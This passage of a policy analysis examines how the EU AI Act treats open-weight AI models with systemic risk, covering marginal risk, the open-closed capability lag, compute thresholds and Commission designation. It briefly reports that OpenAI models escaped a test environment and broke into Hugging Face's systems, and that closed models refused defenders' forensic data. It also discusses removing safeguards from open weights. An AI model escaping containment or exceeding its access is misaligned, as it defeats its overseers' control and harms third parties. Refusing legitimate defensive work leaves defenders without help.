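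This premise is plausible for the documentation that goes to the authorities. The AI Office has to judge whether a provider tested its model properly, which requires knowing how the provider trained and tested it. The Code also requires upper-tier signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. These records partly duplicate the Article 53 documentation, so an open provider that complies with Article 55 will already have produced some of it.

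A similar argument supports requiring an authorised representative. A non-EU provider of an open model in the lower tier has few duties for the AI Office to supervise. In the upper tier, the office may have to ask about an unfinished evaluation or a serious incident, and it helps to have someone in the EU who must respond.

The premise is much weaker for the information that goes to downstream companies. An exempt release already makes public most of the information listed in Annex XII, however powerful the model is. The main thing Annex XII adds is information about the origin and curation of the data. This could help a company understand why a model behaves badly in a certain language, for example, but it would be just as useful for a model below the threshold.

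For open models with systemic risk, lawmakers could have kept the exemption from providing downstream documentation and withdrawn only the exemptions from documenting the model for authorities and appointing a representative. That would have fitted the stated rationale better, but the practical difference is probably small. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a standard form on which signatories record a model's licence, technical specifications, uses, datasets, and computing and energy use. The provider of an open model could copy many of the answers from what it has already published.

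### Whether the rule reflects distrust of openness

Some open developers may suspect that lawmakers excluded powerful open models because they distrusted open release itself, and the negotiating history gives some support for this. In June 2023, Parliament wanted to deny an exemption to open foundation models of every size, including those that posed no unusual danger.

The final rule, by contrast, does not seem to be based on distrust of open models. An open model enters the upper tier no more easily than an equally capable closed one, and has no additional duties once there. The compute presumption is the same for both, and the European Commission's example criteria for designation are capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. Below the threshold, providers of open models have fewer duties than providers of closed ones.

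The Code does treat open release as a possible source of danger. One of its examples of a safety mitigation is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". But a provider needs this measure only if its assessment finds a risk that other measures do not reduce enough. Another of the Code's examples is limiting a paid or free online service to vetted users, so closed providers may also have to delay or restrict a release.

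Nobody can tell from the text what every negotiator thought of open-source AI, but risk can justify the rule even if some people who voted for it had other motives. The more serious complaint is that identical duties can be harder for open providers to meet. A closed provider can respond to a newly discovered danger by changing its filters or blocking certain users, while the provider of an open-weight model has to rely mainly on what it did before release.

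## Does publishing the weights lower the risk?

A full exemption would make sense only if open release made powerful models reliably safe, and the evidence does not show that it does. Public weights help researchers and defenders, but the evidence that they prevent harm consists mostly of arguments and individual cases. Providers also lose safeguards when they publish the weights, and testers have observed this directly. Whether a particular release raises or lowers the overall risk depends largely on what people could already do without it.

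### The industry letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent defence of openness is an open letter to US policymakers dated 24 July 2026, reprinted in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it on X. According to Fortune (2026), it had 25 signatories at that point, including Microsoft and Palantir. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed models, added their names within about a day.

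By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Meta and European companies such as Mistral, SAP and Siemens. EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face also signed. Three years earlier, they had asked EU lawmakers to put heavier duties only on models above a threshold. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, is not on the list.

The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition, give customers more control and improve security. Only the security argument is directly relevant to whether openness lowers the risk. Cheaper models and a wider choice of suppliers are good reasons for open release, but they don't make a large cyberattack less likely.

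On security, the signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that flaws are easier to find when many people can examine a model. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The signatories also accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. They welcome rigorous evaluation and conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, which the AI Act does not do. They are more likely to disagree with the Act about timing, since they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Article 55 requires providers to look for risks before anyone has been hurt.

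Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because open models compete with the models it sells access to.

ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But he rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, which is close to what the EU already requires.

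### How public weights can reduce risk

Some safety research, such as studying how a model works internally, is impossible without the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's claims and to simulate attacks with the same tools real attackers would have. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models.

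This research can also make other models safer. For example, if someone finds a way to detect deception in an open model, the developers of closed models can try it too. But researchers need only some capable open models for this, and they will usually learn less from the sixth model of similar ability than from the first. The benefit of a new release, like its risk, depends on which models are already available.

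Also in July 2026, open weights helped a company defend itself against an attack. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. ComplexDiscovery explains that the closed models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

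The incident supports two of the letter's arguments, because closed models caused the breach and an open model on the victim's side helped to contain it. It is good evidence that defenders need models that will analyse attack data for them, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download those models. A model that analyses attack data for anyone may be just as useful to the attacker, and closed providers could meet the defenders' need by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version.

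Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

An experiment with a later GLM model, GLM-5.3, supports Papadatos. *Open-weight models*, an overview page by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Defenders had already found and fixed these flaws, but users remained vulnerable until they had the update. Better tools for finding flaws will not protect users if installing the fix is the slow step.

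Open weights also reduce dependence on individual companies. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patient data on its own computers and continue using the model if a provider's service fails. The developer cannot change or withdraw that copy.

But an open model can become a single point of failure too. If thousands of applications use the same few models, a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model can fix such a flaw for every customer at once, while users of an open model are protected only if they install the update.

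### How public weights can add risk

Once the weights are public, a provider can no longer monitor or block users and must rely largely on safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

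According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Removal is therefore common, though the figure doesn't measure how often people have used the altered models to cause harm. An attacker may not need any skill in removing safeguards, since one person can alter a model and publish the result for everyone else.

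Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and offensive cyber operations. When AISI tested two other recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, their safeguards also did little to impede it.

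Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. For example, a company that retrained a model on its customer-service records could end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

Open release also makes it harder to identify AI-generated material. A closed provider can add a hidden watermark to everything its service produces, but someone running their own copy of a model can leave the watermark out. This could help people run large manipulation campaigns, and manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must examine.

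Closed models are not secure either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers bypassed models' safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. Publishing the weights therefore replaces imperfect protection with much weaker protection. The difference still matters because the provider of a closed model can ban a user after noticing repeated suspicious attempts.

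For loss of human control over a model, another of the Code's four risks, Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes the risk worse than closed release does. They conclude the same about "systemic risks", but their use of the term excludes misuse, whereas the AI Act's includes misuse such as large cyberattacks. Z.ai has an interest in playing down the risks of open release, so its acknowledgement that openness makes misuse harder to prevent is more persuasive than its reassurance about the other risks.

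The broadest review of this evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It says that open weights are valuable for research, but that safeguards on open models are easier to remove and nobody can recall a published model. Tse and colleagues cite the report for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

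Many critics would find this view too favourable to open release, but it still assumes that publishing the weights adds risk. Benefits such as cheaper software and better research could make a release worthwhile overall without making a cyberattack less likely.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A 2023 brief by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, led by Rishi Bommasani, made the idea central to the policy debate. ComplexDiscovery reports that they found limited evidence of added danger from open models and cautioned against blanket restrictions. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly recommended monitoring the evidence before restricting release. Both assessments predate the models that AISI tested in 2026, so they are weak evidence about the most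 capable open models today.

The same model can add very different amounts of risk, as the invented numbers in the table illustrate. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model that can write working attacks on hospital software, and all of them could run it if someone published the weights. Closed models may already have this capability, but their safeguards stop some of the criminals from using it.

| What is available before the release | Criminals who already have the capability | Criminals who gain it from the release |
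|---|---|---|
| No model with this capability | 0 | 1,000 |
| Closed models whose safeguards stop 80% of criminals | 200 | 800 |
| Closed models whose safeguards stop 50% of criminals | 500 | 500 |
| An open model with the same capability | 1,000 | 0 |

Releasing a model's weights adds the most risk when no other model has the same capability. If closed models already have it, the release adds less risk, but only because some criminals can already get past those models' safeguards. A provider who argues that "everyone can already do this" therefore has a much better case if an existing open model has the capability than if only closed models do.

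Closed rivals can also help hospitals prepare. If a closed model has had the capability for several months, hospitals and their software suppliers may have used it to find and fix flaws. If they had fixed half of them, the 800 criminals in the second row would have half as many to exploit. If the open model is the first with the capability, hospitals and suppliers can start using it to look for flaws only when the criminals do.

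In practice, fewer than 1,000 criminals might be able to use the model. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, companies other than the developer can host an open model and rent out access, so some users will not need their own hardware.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 was close to the case in the last row of the table. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so on this test the release added little to what people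 could already download.

The best models on the test, open and closed, also scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So the marginal risk was small because other developers had already published similar models, not because these models knew little about the subject.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up, which is a weakness of using marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that is 5% riskier than the previous one. Each can truthfully say that it has added very little, but the tenth model is about 63% riskier than the model they started from. To limit the total increase, regulators would also have to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available two years earlier.

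### How far open models lag behind closed ones

So far, open models have usually followed closed models by several months. If they reached every dangerous capability first, most releases would belong in the first row of the table.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. To measure the lag, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

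The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch's method treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the difference in their scores could plausibly be due to uncertainty. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

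In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. It tested models on 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the individual tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. The networks also had no active defenders, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

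Other estimates for cyber capabilities are similar, as the table shows.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

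It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figure suggests that open models are catching up on cyber tasks. But Epoch's general estimate rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch's October 2026 cyber estimate is also near the top of AISI's range, though the two groups used different tests.

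Even the best open-weight models remain well behind the newest closed ones on cyber tasks. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at these tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the later joint test but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

### What the lag means for harm

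The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, companies with access to it may have four months or more before people can download a similar model without the same safeguards. AISI also describes the lag as a window for preparation, but considers it short.

How much harm follows when open-weight models catch up depends on how many people want to misuse the capability, how many could already get it from closed models, and how much defenders have done in the meantime. The length of the lag doesn't measure that harm. Four months may be enough time for a large software company to fix its products, but not for every hospital that uses them to install the fixes.

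The risk from open models can also grow while their lag stays the same. If closed models become much more capable during a year, so will open models that stay four months behind. In April 2026, AISI saw the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. It warned that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

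Cost can also change the risk at a given level of capability. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times. Lower prices help attackers, but they also help defenders test their own systems, so prices alone are not enough to tell which side gains more.

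The estimates should not be applied to every danger. AISI says its results cannot support conclusions about capabilities other than cyber. In OpenAI's biology test in August 2025, open models were almost level with a leading closed model, while cyber tests still showed a lag of many months.

### Whether the evidence supports an exemption

A blanket exemption would treat every open model as if its marginal risk were close to zero. That may be true of a model that only matches what people can already download, but it is unlikely to be true of the first open model with a dangerous capability. An average lag of four months does not guarantee that the next open release will be behind in every area. One well-documented case of an open model helping defenders, at Hugging Face, is not enough to show that open release usually prevents more harm than it causes.

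The evidence does not support a general ban on powerful open models either. Some releases add little risk, and their benefits for research and defence may outweigh that risk.

A case-by-case approach fits the evidence best. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes one version, in which developers publish the weights if the model meets concrete, testable safety criteria and otherwise wait. The Code of Practice already leaves some room for this, because it calls for mitigation in proportion to the risk.

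To show that its model adds little risk, however, a provider would have to test what the model can do, compare it with models already available, and find out how well its safeguards work after people modify it. Article 55 already requires much of this work.

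## How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

A model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, and the Commission can also designate a model. Both routes apply regardless of the model's licence, although open release makes some relevant facts easier for the Commission to establish and others harder.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, places a model in the tier if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The 10^25 compute figure is a shortcut for applying this definition. The article names no benchmark or passing score, so in practice providers have to rely on compute.

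### Estimating training compute

A rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a text model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and active parameters are the ones the model uses to process each token. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic steps training takes for each parameter and token, with about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

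Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25.

The European Commission gives the same formula with total parameters instead of active ones, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the invented model had a trillion parameters in total, the dense formula would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times too high. The Commission's more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Parameters that a model doesn't use for a token add no operations, so the formula should use active parameters for mixtures of experts.

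A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. For example, 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 52 days, perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Every operation counts equally, regardless of its numerical precision.

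The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. The provider has to document its method and assumptions, which would matter if the AI Office later questioned the figure.

### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, not just the main training run. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The table shows how the Commission's more detailed rules apply to the invented model.

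| Activity | Invented compute, in 10^24 FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 9 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | 0.5 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | 1.5 | Yes |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.2 | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff better methods | 2 | No |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | 30 | No |

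The training compute that counts totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, even though pre-training alone stayed below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. Developers don't have to count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may not be able to tell it from other public data. If the hypothetical developer had published its synthetic data, its total could have fallen to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Publishing data is therefore a rare way that openness could affect a model's tier, although publishing the weights doesn't change the count.

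The last row of the table matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with less training compute. A company could keep a large model private and publish a capable distilled version that falls below the compute threshold. It would still have to count the compute used to generate any private training data with the larger model.

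It is unclear whether a distilled version counts as a separate model from the original. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, but says distillation makes the boundaries hard to draw. A distilled version of a model already in the tier may therefore be in the tier too, even if its own compute figure is low.

Developers who build on existing weights must count the compute used to train those weights. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. The addition is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider, and the combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts its model above the 10^25 threshold.

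If the original model is already in the tier, the Commission presumes that a modified version also has high-impact capabilities when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a downloader cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Notifying the Commission

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers of large models have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the invented developer's plan totalled 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission months before it had any weights to publish. Early notice matters more for an open-weight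 model because nobody can recall it after release.

A provider whose planned compute is below the threshold must still monitor its compute during training and throughout the model's life. If the provider trains the model further after release, that compute is added to the model's total.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the Commission's decision.

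Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would be especially useful to companies that run their own copies of an open model, because they may have no contract or regular contact with its provider.

### Could an open licence rebut the presumption?

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission will consider whether the provider has "manifestly" called the presumption into question. The evidence can include benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected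 use of tools.

The Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond before rejecting its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider, and a provider with a qualifying open licence would regain the open-source exemption. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

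A provider's most promising argument against classification is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The model's licence is irrelevant to this argument, but the gap between open and closed models may help. The law measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models, which the European Commission expects to improve over time. An open model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be far behind closed models trained with many times as much. Its provider could then present a serious case, as could the provider of a closed model with the same scores.

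The Commission has not specified how far behind the leading models a model must be to no longer count as one of the most advanced. If the best open models trail closed ones by only four months, their providers may struggle to show that these models are not among the most advanced. A provider has a stronger argument if its model is also well behind the best open models.

A provider could instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risk, perhaps by arguing that open release helps defenders more than attackers. But a licence does not change the model, so it seems unlikely to be one of the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission has also ruled out relying on safeguards at this stage, and would probably treat benefits to defenders the same way, as something to weigh in the risk assessment.

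A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, even if it adds no new danger. A provider therefore can't avoid the systemic-risk tier by arguing that its release adds almost no marginal risk because people can already download an equally capable model.

Openness could still help a provider prove its case. If the provider has published earlier models, the Commission can check whether they performed as forecast. If they did, the provider's forecast for the new model would be more credible. If the new model's weights are already public, the Commission can run the benchmarks itself. In both cases, the model's limited capabilities would justify taking it out of the tier, and openness would only make them easier to verify.

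### Designation

The Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a model with systemic risk if it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The systemic-risk duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

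The provider can request a reassessment six months after the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Evidence that newer models are far more capable could qualify, but repeating that the model is open would not.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria, which the AI Act Service Desk describes as the basis for an "overall assessment", so no single criterion has to decide the outcome. The table shows how the criteria, as listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, apply to a model that anyone can download.

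| Criterion | How easily the Commission can assess a downloadable model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Easily, from the published files |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | With difficulty, unless the provider discloses more than the public summary |
| (c) Training compute | By estimation, if the provider discloses the number of tokens or its use of chips |
| (d) Types of input and output | Easily, by running the model |
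| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Well for benchmarks, but users decide which tools their copies can access |
| (f) Reach in the internal market | With difficulty, because many users never register |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Only for services that require registration |

The open-source exemption makes the data and compute criteria harder to assess, because exempt providers don't have to produce the documentation that would normally describe a model's data and compute. The Commission can request this information instead, but it first needs a reason to look at the model.

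Benchmarks are easier to run on an open-weight model, because the Commission can download it and test it without the provider's cooperation. For a closed model, the Commission may have to request access under the procedure in the 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex.

A score for the published model may still understate what people can do with it. A company might connect its copy to a web browser and software for running code, so that the model can complete long tasks it could not complete alone. The provider of a closed service can limit the tools available there. The Commission would have to test an open model with the tools that users could reasonably add, because the provider's own choice of tools is a poor guide to how others will use the model.

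### Counting the users of a downloadable model

Under criterion (f), the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if it "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The provider of a closed model can usually count its business customers, but the provider of an open-weight model may know only how many times people have downloaded it from a repository.

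Download counts are a poor measure of how many users a model has. One company's software might download the same model 50 times, while another company might download it once and copy it to 1,000 computers. Other companies can also host the model and sell access to customers, who register with the host. Download counts also don't show whether a user is a business or where it is established.

Suppose a closed model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU. An open model has 3,000 registered business users on its developer's paid service, and another 20,000 EU businesses run their own copies without registering. The open model reaches almost twice as many businesses, but on a narrow reading only the closed model meets the presumption.

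The Commission could try a broader reading, because the text refers to businesses to which the model "has been made available", whether or not they use it. It might argue that a model on a repository with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is available to all of them. But this reading could cover almost every model on the repository, including ones nobody has downloaded. The criterion would then be nearly useless for measuring reach, so courts would need a good reason to adopt this reading.

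The presumption is only one way to show a model's reach. The Commission could also consider download figures, customer numbers from hosting companies, and the number of products and modified models built on the original. These figures would overlap and could not give an exact total, but an overall assessment does not require one.

The number of registered end-users has the same weakness. If the developer also runs a popular chatbot, its accounts cover only some of the model's users. The count leaves out people who use the model through a bank's customer-service system or on their own laptops, so a low number is weak evidence that few people use it.

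It is also uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model only because it is widely used. Article 51 allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and Recital 111 mentions reach as an alternative to those capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a small but widely used open model could argue that reach alone is not enough. The Commission would have a much safer case if it showed both wide use and unusual capabilities.

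### DeepSeek and the limits of the compute presumption

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, exposed a weakness of the compute presumption in early 2025. The company claimed to have built its model with less computing power than competing models and at a fraction of their cost. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He also said that many models were probably already above the threshold.

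No single threshold can address both of these developments because they require opposite changes. A higher threshold would exclude models that used a lot of compute but are no longer among the most advanced. A lower one would cover more efficient models, but also many weaker models that used the same amount of compute.

Under the Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate an efficient model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Out-Law thought the Commission was highly likely to consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whether or not it met the threshold.

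A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to notify the Commission and rebut the presumption that the model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission has to identify it, assess it and justify designating it, while people continue to download it.

Article 51 may cover an efficient frontier model even if the Commission hasn't designated it, since a model can have high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. The European Commission says the duties apply from the moment a model has those capabilities. But it also says that, unless a delegated act adds further criteria, a provider has to notify only if the model meets the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. The provider of an efficient frontier model could therefore owe the systemic-risk duties without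 having had to notify anyone. Designating the model would settle whether the duties apply.

Regnier said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can do this through delegated acts, which change certain details of a law without reopening the whole text. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains no such change. The Commission's guidelines, which set out the detailed counting rules, date from July 2025. A law-firm update on Mondaq gives their date as 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 18 July 2025.

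Recital 111 would also allow future thresholds to reflect how a provider places a model on the market. The Commission could therefore consider a separate threshold or indicator for downloadable models, though the current presumption does not distinguish them from other models.

### ESM3 and models that are not general-purpose

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could make biological weapons easier to develop but is not currently subject to the Act's systemic-risk duties.

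The family has three sizes, and only the smallest has public weights.

| Version | Access |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Downloadable weights |
| 7 billion parameters | Only through the developer's API |
| 98 billion parameters | Only through the developer's API |

The API includes safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version because a malicious user could run it on their own computer. They say it has the same core functions as the larger models, although they expect those to do better on difficult tasks.

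ESM3 cannot enter the tier by either route because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models. ESM3 generates proteins, not the language, images or video specified in the Commission's working test for such models. The Commission also gives a model trained only to simulate physical systems as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act is less clear than the guidelines. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as general. ESM3 learns by filling in hidden parts of proteins, which is a form of self-supervision, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters. It can perform several tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether variety within one scientific field is enough to make a model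 general.

Annex XIII supports their argument to some extent, because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. It also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type, which suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots. But lawmakers may have been thinking of general-purpose models that process biological sequences as well as text, so the example does not prove that they wanted to include models that work only with proteins.

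The reported training compute also doesn't match the reported model size and training data. Qureshi and colleagues say that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold but ten times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. They also report that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. From those numbers, the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 165 times less than the reported figure.

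The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which the same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest version would have reached 10^23 FLOP only if the developer had trained it on the full data about 15 times. Unless the developer did so, the only downloadable version fails both the compute and language parts of the Commission's test. The Commission can make exceptions for unusually versatile models below the compute threshold, but this one would need a bigger exception than the paper suggests.

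The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and that they haven't tested them by experiment. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Their analysis is a good reason to test ESM3, but it would be weak support for designating the model based on its capabilities.

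Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy. The Commission would first have to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly to designate ESM3 under Article 51. They would prefer it to revise the guidelines too, for example by recognising models that perform many tasks within one specialised field. The Commission could do this without new legislation, but developers could still challenge its interpretation in court. An amendment letting it designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose would be more secure, but Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

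## Open-weight releases above and near the line

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, xAI's Grok-2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 2 probably did. Anyone can download the weights of all four. They reached the market in 2024, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The open-weight models of 2026 get no such delay. Providers of any that are above the threshold have been subject to the systemic-risk duties since the day of release. It is also harder to tell whether these models are above the threshold, because outsiders often know a model's size but not how much data it was trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training compute alone is within 3% of the threshold, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is probably above it.

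### Where each model stands

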